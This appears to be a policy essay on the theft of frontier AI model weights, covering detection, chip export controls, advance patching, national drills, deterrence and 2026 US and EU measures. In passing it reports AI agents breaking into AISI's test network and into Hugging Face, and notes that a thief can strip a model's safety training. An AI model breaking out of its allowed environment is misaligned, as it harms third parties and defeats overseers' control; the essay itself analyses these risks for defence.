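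Hacking is the easiest of these to guard against with software patches, because defenders can run the same model first, find the flaws it would find for an attacker, and repair them. But if the model can find 200 flaws in a widely used program and defenders repair 95% of them before the thief starts looking, ten remain, and the thief may need only one. The repairs also protect only those who install them, and developers introduce new flaws as they change the program.

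Fraud and influence operations have no equivalent of a software update. A bank can require its staff to phone a customer back before making a large payment, but staff have to do it every time, even when the supposed customer is in a hurry. Against biological weapons, defenders would have to restrict dangerous materials, detect outbreaks sooner or produce treatments faster. Those measures help against a weapon from any source, but many take years.

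A lab cannot patch a stolen copy of its model. If it discovers that its hosted model gives dangerous help, it can retrain the model and switch every customer to the new version, but the thief keeps the old one. The thief can also remove the stolen model's safeguards. The *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* talk reports that Palisade spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a Meta model released in 2023. Doing the same to a much larger model would cost more, but still very little compared with training one.

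Some of the recovery work for a breached network also applies after a model's weights are stolen. Much of it is ordinary security maintenance, which is worth doing whether or not anybody has stolen a model. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August 2026 that AI was scaling up the exploitation of existing gaps and did not yet create access "where cyber-hygiene is sound". That claim has been harder to defend since two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardened network in tests in December. But the network lacked the latest security updates, so the tests don't show that patching is futile.

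### Noticing that a copy exists

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a copy can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, two Chinese groups had versions of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published them.

One group, APT31, used an exploit called Jian that gave an intruder full control of a Windows computer. Lockheed Martin's security team caught it in use and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017. Itkin and Cohen (*The Story of Jian*, 2021) later noticed an unusual table of settings in the exploit, searched for other programs with the same table, and found two of the leaked NSA tools. One of these, EpMe, dated from 2013 and attacked the same flaw.

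They concluded that APT31 had obtained EpMe's files and built its own version by 2014, more than two years before the leak. The public learned about this in February 2021, over six years after the copying. The NSA may have known much earlier and kept quiet.

The other group, Buckeye, used a version of an NSA back door against a target in Hong Kong in March 2016. Symantec's *Buckeye* says nobody knows how the group got the tool. One possibility is that the group rebuilt it from network traffic captured during an NSA attack. If so, Buckeye got the tool without anyone breaking into the NSA. The agency exposed the tool by using it, much as a lab exposes its model to distillation by answering customers' questions.

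Itkin and Cohen could trace Jian only because APT31 used it on a target that caught it and because the Shadow Brokers had published the original. An intelligence service that used a stolen model only for its own analysis would leave neither clue. A lab could train its model to give a strange answer to a secret phrase and try the phrase on suspicious services. But this works only if the thief lets outsiders use the model, and further training might remove the behaviour.

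The lab also can't watch for misuse of a stolen copy the way it can with its hosted model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, collecting credentials and sorting stolen data. Anthropic could see this because the model ran on its own service. If the group had used a stolen copy, only the victims could have noticed.

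The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that most state attacks go undetected, citing as evidence that most names on leaked NSA target lists never appear in public disclosures. This is suggestive, but some victims may have noticed an attack and not disclosed it, and the NSA may never have attacked some of the listed targets.

Until the weights are stolen, the assume-breach approach applies as it does anywhere else, and a lab should watch for intruders preparing to copy them. After the theft, detection no longer ends the harm, but it still gives other people time to prepare. If a stolen model would stay ahead of anything publicly available for a year, a lab that discovers the theft after one month can give 11 months' warning, compared with only two months if discovery takes ten.

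### Learning without real cases

Companies get better at handling intrusions partly because they have so many. Security staff can compare this month's response with last month's, and investigators can study thousands of breaches elsewhere. Labs have no confirmed theft of frontier weights to learn from, and their clean record tells them less than they might think:

chance of a clean record = (1 − yearly risk)^(number of years)

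A lab with a 45% risk of theft each year would still have about a 5% chance of going five years without one (0.55⁵). By the usual statistical standard, five years without a theft therefore rule out only a yearly risk above 45%. Pooling five labs over five years lowers that limit to about 11%. Even this assumes the labs would have noticed any theft and that the next year will resemble the past five. The second assumption is especially doubtful because attackers have more reason to steal a model now than they did in 2021.

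A lab can still rehearse most of the theft without putting the real weights at risk. Its red team can try to steal a dummy file of the same size, while the lab measures how far the team gets and how soon anyone notices. Microsoft runs the same kind of exercise on its cloud services.

The aftermath is harder to practise, but never practising it leaves problems undiscovered until a real attack. Before WannaCry, Britain's health department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack but hadn't tested it locally. The National Audit Office found that when the attack came, it wasn't immediately clear who should lead. Many organisations couldn't email the national bodies because their email was infected or they had switched it off as a precaution, so staff used WhatsApp on their own phones. An afternoon's tabletop exercise could have revealed these problems beforehand.

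A lab could hold a similar exercise with its government, its cloud providers and the companies an attacker might target first. They would find out whether they had each other's phone numbers and who had authority to announce the theft, but they would learn little about what a foreign intelligence service would do with the model.

Learning from failure also only works when the failures are tolerable. A lab can tolerate losing a dummy file repeatedly, but the theft of its most capable model would be too harmful to treat as a useful first lesson, so the lab has to get more of its defences right before the first real attempt.

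### Who bears the loss

When the NSA lost its tools, most of the damage fell on others. NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck, FedEx's European subsidiary and the food producer Mondelēz, and stopped operations at a port in Mumbai. The White House estimated its damage at more than $10 billion, according to EuRepoC (2023), a research project that tracks cyberattacks.

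The leak was only partly to blame for that sum. Russian officers chose to launch the attack, the tax software gave them a way in, and stolen credentials helped NotPetya spread. But the companies it hit had no say in whether the NSA kept its tools or how well it guarded them.

Microsoft compared the WannaCry case to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. It argued that governments should report software flaws to the companies that can fix them instead of stockpiling them. Microsoft had a commercial interest in making this argument and in drawing attention away from the flaw in its own product. Still, a useful lesson from the argument is that, before a theft, an owner can tell the likely victims what they need to fix.

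Ordinary breaches also harm outsiders, such as the people in OPM's files, but a lab whose weights are stolen may escape most of the harm. It keeps its own copy and can go on selling access. A thief who offered the stolen model to the public would struggle to undercut a lab with more chips and a newer model on the way. The lab might lose part of its lead, some customers' trust and perhaps a few lawsuits, while other people deal with the consequences of how the thief uses the model.

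Thieves may also be less careful with a model than the lab that built it. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* points out that developers' plans for controlling advanced models require a lot of caution. Someone who feels enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to follow those plans, and may rush to make it more capable.

Losses to outsiders change how much security is worth buying. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and certain controls would reduce the chance of theft by five percentage points. The controls are worth $100 million to the lab and $1.1 billion to the lab and everyone else combined. If they cost $300 million, a lab that counts only its own losses will reject them. The usual way to budget under assume breach still works, but somebody has to include outsiders' losses in the calculation.

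### What a thief needs to run the model

A thief may have trouble making use of stolen technology. Su Bin, a Chinese citizen, pleaded guilty to taking part in a years-long conspiracy to hack American defence contractors and send military data to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty*. AIN (2016) quoted emails in which Su wrote that test plans and blueprints for the F-35, an American stealth fighter, would help China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels". In 2014 a Chinese company publicly flew a new fighter, the FC-31, and AIN said the stolen data partly explained its resemblance to the F-35.

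An aircraft that looks like an F-35 may not perform like one. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to bring its fighters up to American standards, even with espionage. A country that steals blueprints still needs factories, trained workers, and experience in getting thousands of parts to work together.

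China later developed the FC-31 into the J-35A, which it displayed at an air show in 2024, ten years after the FC-31's public debut. Nobody can say how long the work would have taken without the stolen data, but the case suggests that the victim of a design theft may have years to stay ahead.

The lab would have much less time, because the thief gets a model that is already trained. Running it only requires enough chips with enough memory, which are fairly easy to find for a small installation. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 15 of them could hold two terabytes of weights. If the thief stores each weight in four bits instead of 16, four chips are enough. A working installation needs some extra memory for the text it is processing, but a criminal group with a few hundred thousand dollars could probably afford one.

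Running the model at scale is much harder. Suppose each chip can run one AI agent on average. A thief with 5,000 chips could run 5,000 agents, while a lab with 500,000 chips could run 500,000. This difference matters a great deal for automating scientific research or serving a whole country's businesses.

Some of the worst uses of a stolen model would take relatively little computing power. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price in AISI's test, a thousand attacks on a well-defended network would cost about $168,000. A group that wanted advice on making a weapon would need only one copy of the model.

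The need for hardware also offers less protection against some thieves than others. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Most governments would therefore struggle to make full use of a stolen model, but China, the country American officials worry about most, would have much less difficulty.

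A shortage of chips limits how much a thief can do at once with stolen weights, much as internal barriers limit an intruder in a breached network. It also gives the rest of the world more time to respond. The theft can still do harm, so this property only partly favours the defender.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

OPM's experts worried that stolen fingerprints could become more useful as technology improved, but a stolen model usually becomes less useful because people can eventually get an equally good one without stealing it. The best measure of this is the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

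In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report how it compared with leading closed models on hacking tests.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
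| Complete attacks on that network, out of ten | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had access to all of these abilities. A thief can remove the safeguards too, so this comparison is a good way to judge what an attacker would gain from a theft. In July, stolen weights would have given an attacker abilities that no open-weight model came close to, especially in writing exploits.

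The gap may not last long. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, only about three months after the first model did. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the remaining gap as real but narrowing. Developers on both sides have since released stronger models, so the July scores are already out of date.

If a model's advantage over freely available ones halves every four months, then:

remaining advantage = initial advantage × 0.5^(months ÷ 4)

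A thief who gets the weights on the day the lab finishes the model has the full advantage. That falls to a quarter if the theft happens eight months later, and to an eighth after a year. A lab can therefore prevent much of the harm by delaying the theft long enough, even if it can't prevent it. Assume breach carries over well here, because network defenders also use barriers to delay intruders.

A stolen model loses value only relative to other models, however, and can still do everything it could do on the day of the theft. It stops adding to the danger only because others can now do the same things with legally obtained models. If the model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, defenders still have to repair those flaws to make the world safer, even after a second model learns to find them.

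A thief can also improve the stolen model. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in AI capability increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power on each answer. As these methods become public, a thief with capable engineers could apply them to the stolen weights. The copy would then lose its advantage more slowly than if it were left unchanged.

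Labs may also keep their best models for internal use, so the gap with open-weight models could grow without outsiders noticing. If those models speed up AI research, the benefit of stealing one would continue after the model was outdated. The calculation with a four-month half-life is most reliable for a model that the public can already use and that does little to speed up research.

### A large file that few people need to read

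Transferring a cyber weapon between continents can be as simple as sending an email, as Itkin and Cohen put it. A two-terabyte model would need about 80,000 emails with 25-megabyte attachments, or 5,000 if the thief first compressed it 16-fold. A lab can therefore rely heavily on egress limits, whereas the NSA could hardly have done so for a small exploit.

The number of people who need the secret also matters. The F-35's designs were spread across many companies that had to work on them together. According to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the intruders started with the less secure companies and used them to reach others. A lab can give millions of customers a model's answers without sharing the file that holds its weights. Nevo told AI Frontiers that even the strictest protections would affect only small groups working directly on the most advanced models,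 because most of a lab's work doesn't require reading their full weights.

The assume-breach approach applies fully here, and may even work better than in an ordinary company. Segmentation and least privilege are hardest to apply to things everybody uses every day, such as email and shared documents. A file that a few programs read and almost nobody needs to open is much easier to isolate.

Labs lose some of this advantage when they install the weights on thousands of machines to serve the public, often in other companies' data centres. They keep more of it for models used only internally, which can run in fewer places. The advantage is greatest for retired models. Nobody needs to run them, so the lab can encrypt one copy of the weights, take it offline and delete the rest.

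## What a national strategy that expects theft would need

A lab can't take back a stolen model, and much of the harm may fall on people who had no say in how the lab guarded it. A government can warn those people, pay for defences that no single victim would buy, and threaten the thief. It can do most of this better if it prepares before a theft.

### Two American plans for compromised systems

The US military faced a similar problem before frontier models existed. In May 2011 the Defense Department asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, how its forces could keep fighting when attackers had got into their computers. The board's 24-member task force wrote in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that "the adversary is in our networks."

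The task force had heard how the department's own small red teams, using tools that anyone could download, quickly disrupted military exercises so badly that the organisers typically had to start again without the intrusion. It sorted attackers into six tiers and recommended different responses.

| Attackers | What they can do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers I and II | Exploit known flaws | Ordinary defences, properly maintained |
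| Tiers III and IV | Discover new flaws | Defences, plus plans for managing the consequences |
| Tiers V and VI | Spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws, even in strongly protected systems | Deterrence as well, because no defence will fully hold |

The task force thought protecting every military system from the top tiers was "neither feasible nor affordable". It proposed protecting nuclear forces and a small part of the conventional ones, which would give the president a non-nuclear way to respond to a crippling cyberattack. For example, the air force might reserve 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds for this purpose alone, and keep them and their computers separate from the rest.

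Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, extended this thinking beyond the military. In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), he argued that the features that make computer systems useful also make their users less secure. For instance, gathering data in one database makes it easier for the owner to use and for a thief to steal. His summary, reprinted in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, proposes as a minimum standard that the country never let its systems become so insecure that it would probably be unwilling to make a decision fundamental to its security, or unable to act on one.

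Danzig wanted the government to meet this standard by deliberately giving up some of the benefits of computers. It could make important systems do less so that they have fewer flaws, or keep people and non-digital equipment involved. The first recommendation in Danzig (2015), a set of slides also titled *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, was to presume that critical systems are vulnerable.

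Danzig's standard is a good way to decide what to prepare for in case weights are stolen. If a rival stole a model that could shut down American ports, a president who knew this might hesitate to defend an ally. A national strategy would aim to keep the ports working well enough that the theft doesn't change the president's decision.

But neither plan covers how to deal with a stolen copy. The task force noted that the military and its contractors had already suffered "staggering losses" of design information, but nothing it proposed would have recovered any of it.

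### Why four labs are harder to protect than one

A country with several frontier labs can lose a model from any of them. If each lab has the same yearly risk, and the risks are independent, then:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − yearly risk at each lab)^(number of labs)

If four labs each have a 10% risk of losing a model in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 34% over one year and 57% over two. Bringing the national risk down to 10% a year would require every lab to cut its own to about 2.6%. One careless lab can also undo much of the others' work. If three labs cut their risk to 1% and the fourth stays at 10%, the country still has about a 13% chance of losing a model each year.

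This changes the choice between relying on a monopoly and preparing for theft. In the earlier example with two plans, preparing was better if the chance of theft was above one in six, or about 17%. With the same payoffs, a single lab facing a 10% chance of theft would do better to rely on keeping its model, while a government facing a 34% chance would do better to prepare.

The risks aren't independent. Labs use some of the same cloud providers, chips and software, so one flaw could expose several of them. In the extreme case, where the same break-in opens all four labs, the yearly chance of theft falls back to 10%, but the thief gets four models. Spies will also probably try the lab that is easiest to rob, though a theft from the fourth-best lab may matter much less than one from the leader. The 34% figure is therefore an illustration, but the government's risk will be at least as high as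 that of the most exposed lab.

Most parts of assume breach have some national counterpart.

| In a company's network | In a national strategy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Incident reports from labs, and intelligence on rivals' models | A thief can use a copy quietly |
| Containment | Control of the chips needed to run stolen models | One copy needs very few chips |
| Recovery | Defences prepared before a capability spreads | People install repairs slowly |
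| Exercises | National drills with agreed triggers | Evidence of a theft will usually be ambiguous |
| Eviction | No equivalent, so proposals turn to deterrence | The victim has to identify the thief |

### How a government would find out

A government could learn about a theft from the lab that suffered it. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. But it counts the theft of a model's weights as one only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. An intelligence service that copied a model and used it quietly would probably not trigger a report.

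The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what a strategy that expects theft would need. Companies that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning of them. Signing is voluntary, though, and Meta refused to sign.

Fred Heiding and Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, want AI labs to be required to report incidents. But in their Foreign Affairs essay, which appears online as QOSHE's *America's Endangered AI* (2026), they observe that companies often hide breaches because they fear investigations and penalties. A lab might call for help sooner if the responders could not also fine it. Singapore puts its response teams in its digital ministry, and Australia gives the agency that helps victims no power to enforce the law.

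Danzig suggested collecting near misses too, as aviation does through voluntary reports. In a near miss at a lab, an intruder might reach a machine that handles weights but leave without copying them. These reports would be especially useful because there are no confirmed thefts of frontier weights to study. If four labs each had two near misses a year and shared them, each lab could learn from eight.

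The US government might not need a new law to require AI companies to report breaches. In April, Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that the agency responsible for transport security had imposed cybersecurity rules on pipelines and railways under both Biden and Trump (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). CISA has a similar role for information technology, so it may be able to order these reports. But Lohn also said that CISA was short of staff after layoffs and that repeated government shutdowns had interrupted its work.

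The government could also look for signs of theft in other countries' models. In *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to track rivals' computing power, models and researchers. They estimate that China's AI industry is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If a Chinese company matched an American model one month after its completion, without an obvious training run of its own, analysts would have some reason to suspect theft.

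Analysts would also have to consider other explanations for a rival's sudden progress, such as distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that the three agencies had accused six Chinese firms of using large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If analysts initially put the probability of theft at 20%, and the rival's progress is three times as likely if it has stolen the weights as if it hasn't, their estimate should rise to about 43%. That is high enough to justify warning hospitals and power companies, but it is a weak basis for punishing a country.

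The theft of an unreleased model would be even harder for analysts to recognise. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney consider the theft of such internal models the real danger to American interests. Rosen and Covino therefore want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, to test internal models as well as those that companies plan to release. If CAISI had tested a model before its theft, officials would at least know what the thief could do with it.

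### Limiting what a thief can run

A thief needs specialised chips to run a frontier model, so a government can try to limit the damage by controlling who gets them. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, although it loosened the rules in late 2025. Lohn told the commission that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. As of April, China had bought none of the chips allowed under the looser rules, apparently because its government wanted companies to use domestic ones.

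One way to find smuggled chips is to make them prove roughly where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in the Malaysian data centre where its owner says it is, but not in China. A slow reply proves much less, because an overloaded network can also cause a delay. The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip and answers from another machine.

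Two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Bill Huizenga, proposed a bill in 2025 to collect location information from chips. Lohn accepts that such checks have drawbacks and that smugglers may evade them, but thinks the chips are valuable enough to justify some sacrifices. He also says the bureau that enforces the export rules is underfunded. Heiding and Inglis would go further by letting operators isolate or shut down chips that leave their permitted locations.

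These controls, like any shortage of chips, mainly limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief can run. A criminal group could perhaps rent the few chips it needs under a false name, and a state with its own chip industry could run many copies on hardware that no American rule covers.

### Repairing the damage in advance

Defenders who wait for a theft before they start repairs will probably be too late. In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, made a similar argument about AI misuse in general. The cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so efforts to contain a dangerous capability work only for a while. She calls the time between its first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and argues that society should use it to prepare.

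A theft shortens this buffer for the thief:

months of exposure = months needed to find, repair and install − months before the attacker has the capability

Suppose a lab finishes a model that can find a new kind of software flaw, and equally good models become freely available nine months later. If defenders need three months to find and repair the flaws and another five to install the repairs everywhere, they finish with a month to spare. Now suppose spies steal the model after two months. Their intelligence service can attack some unrepaired systems for the next six months, but other attackers have to wait until month nine, when the repairs are already installed. The preparation was therefore worth doing even though the theft happened before it was complete.

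Anthropic's Project Glasswing is one example. Lohn supports giving defenders this kind of early access but warns that installing patches is harder than writing them. Some machines are hard to shut down or restart, and patches occasionally crash the computers they're meant to protect. Attackers can also study a published patch to work out the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. AI speeds this up, so rushing out thousands of patches could give attackers thousands of new methods.

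People who find a software flaw usually give its maker 90 days' notice before making it public. Lohn suggests that the notice period should depend partly on how many flaws the finder reports at once. The finder might also have to write and thoroughly test the fix, because some software maintainers already get more reports than they can handle.

AI companies also hold long lists of unfixed software flaws, which give spies another reason to break in. A thief can use such a list without the model or any chips. The list is also small, so an egress limit designed for a two-terabyte file won't protect it. Whoever runs a project like Glasswing should guard the list about as carefully as the weights.

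The US government has begun to organise this work through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate how companies and agencies find and fix software flaws. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury leads the clearinghouse and industry takes part voluntarily. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better federal tools, including access to advanced models. These are sensible choices because small organisations often have nobody whose main job is to install fixes.

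Rosen and Covino propose that CISA and the NSA also run a trial programme that uses AI to attack federal networks, and that national laboratories test AI defences for industrial equipment. They warn that giving defenders early access works only if agencies share the defenders' findings quickly enough for others to act on them.

### Drills and agreed triggers

A country can practise for a theft the way a company practises for an intrusion. In February 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the US military to include realistic cyberattacks in its exercises. The task force described exercises that had to restart without the intrusion, which suggests how such an order can fail. If the organisers remove the attack whenever it succeeds, commanders never practise working without their computers.

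A drill about stolen weights could begin with a lab reporting that 125 gigabytes had left its network over a weekend, and that it couldn't tell what was in the data. A two-terabyte model would be about that size after heavy compression. Officials would have to decide whom to warn before the lab knew whether its model had been stolen. They might discover that the hospital staff who most need the warning don't have clearance to hear it.

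Agreeing on triggers in advance would save time in an emergency. Rosen and Covino want intelligence agencies to define signs that a dangerous capability is approaching and tie them to responses such as tighter export controls or more spending on automated defence. They also propose an emergency council that would convene when an incident passed a set level of severity and could call on a reserve of outside experts who already had security clearances.

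The evidence needed should depend on the action. A simple rule is to act when:

chance that the theft is real × harm the action would prevent > cost of acting

Suppose asking power companies to install urgent repairs over a weekend would cost $50 million and prevent $1 billion of damage if the theft were real. Officials should ask once the chance of a real theft passes 5%. Sanctions that would cost $10 billion and prevent $12.5 billion of damage would require an 80% chance. If officials used the same threshold for both, they would request the repairs too late or impose the sanctions too early.

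### Deterrence in place of eviction

No government can take back a stolen model once it is on another country's computers, so some proposals try to make thieves lose more than they gain by stealing a model or using a stolen one.

Heiding and Inglis want the US government to declare that large-scale theft of AI technology is a strategic attack. It would also declare that it will respond with sanctions, tighter export controls, criminal prosecutions and, if necessary, cyber operations that disrupt the adversary's infrastructure. They cite a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, and argue that the weak US response encouraged further cases.

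The catalogue is good evidence that past policy didn't stop the thefts. It doesn't show that harsher penalties would have, since a thief also considers the chance of getting caught:

a theft stops paying when: chance of identification × penalty > value of what is stolen

If a model is worth $5 billion to a state and the victim has a 25% chance of identifying the thief, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion to deter the theft. Sanctions that large would also hurt the country that imposed them, so the thief might not believe the threat. AI may lower the chance of identification. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

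Agreements haven't solved the problem either. Lohn recalled that when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met around 2015, there was hope that China might stop using cyber-espionage for commercial gain. He now hears less optimism. The United States would also find it awkward to treat all theft of secrets as an attack, since its own agencies steal secrets.

The Defense Science Board's case for deterrence is often stronger than the case for deterring theft. Its task force wanted to deter attacks that could cripple the country. Only a few states could carry out such attacks, those states had a lot to lose, and the task force was confident the US could identify the attacker. But on espionage, it wrote that adversaries who had infiltrated American systems were "sometimes detected, sometimes deflected, but almost never deterred".

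A government could therefore threaten to retaliate for what a thief does with the model. If an adversary shuts down a power grid, the victim has visible damage to respond to and doesn't have to prove whose model found the flaw. Such threats would do little to deter an intelligence service that used its stolen copy only for analysis or research.

A more drastic proposal appeared in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks on training and could go as far as physical attacks on data centres. This threat would deter every state from racing for dominance. The paper calls this "mutual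 assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, researchers at RAND, soon questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, on uncertain evidence about how close it is. Other critics doubt that states could agree on which projects are dangerous enough to attack. Sabotage has some precedent in the Stuxnet program, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

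Sabotage is an even poorer remedy for stolen weights. A thief can keep a copy on a few drives, so an attack on a data centre would destroy the chips but probably not every copy. The attack could delay a rival that was using the model to automate research on a huge scale, but it would do very little to hinder a small team using it to look for software flaws.

Strong security and mutual sabotage may also work against each other. If a lab keeps all spies out, a rival government can't see how far the lab has progressed, and it might attack because it fears the worst. Danzig noticed a similar risk with nuclear forces. A country that doubts it can strike back may panic and strike first, so each side has an interest in staying out of the other's nuclear command systems.

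### Laws and policies in 2026

The United States and the EU have adopted parts of such a strategy, mostly for other reasons. The table sorts the main measures and proposals by whether they would do more to prevent theft or to prepare for it.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Prevents theft | Prepares for theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers publish how they protect weights | Reports of some incidents |
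| EU code of practice | In force, voluntary | Signatories set a security goal and meet it | Reports of serious breaches within five days |
| US defence act for fiscal 2026 | Law | Security framework for AI that contractors supply | Little |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary cooperation with labs | Clearinghouse for repairing flaws |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Passed a House committee in April | Penalties aimed mainly at distillation | Little |
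| American AI Security Act | Introduced in September | Little | NSA tests models before release |
| IAPS proposals | Not adopted as a whole | Standards for secure data centres | Intelligence, triggers and an emergency council |

The binding rules don't require much. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights and follow what they publish, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one violation would cost them at most 0.2% of it. Lohn calls the security requirements in SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act generic and abstract, and wants a more specific federal rule.

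Under the EU code, each signatory must name the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others it expects. A lab that expects state spies should therefore plan for them, but the code largely leaves it to the lab to judge whether to expect them.

In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as insiders and theft. The department can enforce such a framework through its contracts, but only on companies that want its business. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the 2027 act and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A separate bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements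 and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

Other federal measures concern distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that a White House memorandum in April accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before. Lohn thought the bill might be too weak to deter model theft. It could still settle whether distillation is illegal, which he said is uncertain under existing laws on hacking, copyright and economic espionage.

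Executive Order 14409 does more to prepare for theft than most of these. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it directs agencies to harden the government's own systems and to work with companies on AI security. The order rules out mandatory licensing of new models, but Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the framework that followed a "de facto" licensing system. As of 13 October the administration hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it allowed companies to share them with foreign governments.

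There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how labs guard their weights. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". But hospitals and allied governments need to see a plan before they can rehearse their parts in it.

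Two proposals in Congress would change the voluntary approach. The American AI Security Act, introduced by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make developers give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to test whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The tests are meant to catch dangerous models, but officials would also learn from them what a thief could do with a stolen model. Because the bill covers models before release, it might miss those that labs keep for internal use.

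Suhas Subramanyam, another member of the House, wants to add AI containment language to a bill called the FRONTIER Act. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) connects this proposal to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Rules that keep agents inside their test environments could also help keep weights inside a lab.

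A government can improve prevention while it prepares for theft, because the two mostly need different people. The engineers who isolate a lab's servers are not the ones who install fixes at a rural hospital. This matters because some people think the strategy gives too little weight to prevention. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, criticised Washington for regulating lightly while Chinese intelligence services were very likely targeting American labs.

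### Whether the country can afford it

The military's plan gives a rough idea of which parts are expensive. In 2013 the task force estimated that better intelligence, stronger everyday defences and a change in the department's security culture would each cost less than $50 million a year. Protecting the nuclear and conventional forces would cost more than $500 million a year and take three to five years.

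An AI strategy would probably follow a similar pattern. Rosen and Covino ask for at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Drills and incident reports would cost little compared with full-scale secure data centres, which might need tens of billions of dollars. A government short of money could start with the cheaper measures, but these depend on skilled staff, and CISA's shortages show that an agency can have a duty without enough people to carry it out.

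Much of the preparation would be useful even without a theft, and Toner's argument for using the buffer doesn't depend on one. Suppose the government spends $1 billion on defences that would prevent $5 billion of damage once attackers have a certain capability. A sceptic who puts the chance of theft at 10% would expect to save only $500 million and would reject the plan. But if there is an 80% chance that attackers will soon get the same capability from a rival's model or a freely available one, the expected saving is $4 billion.

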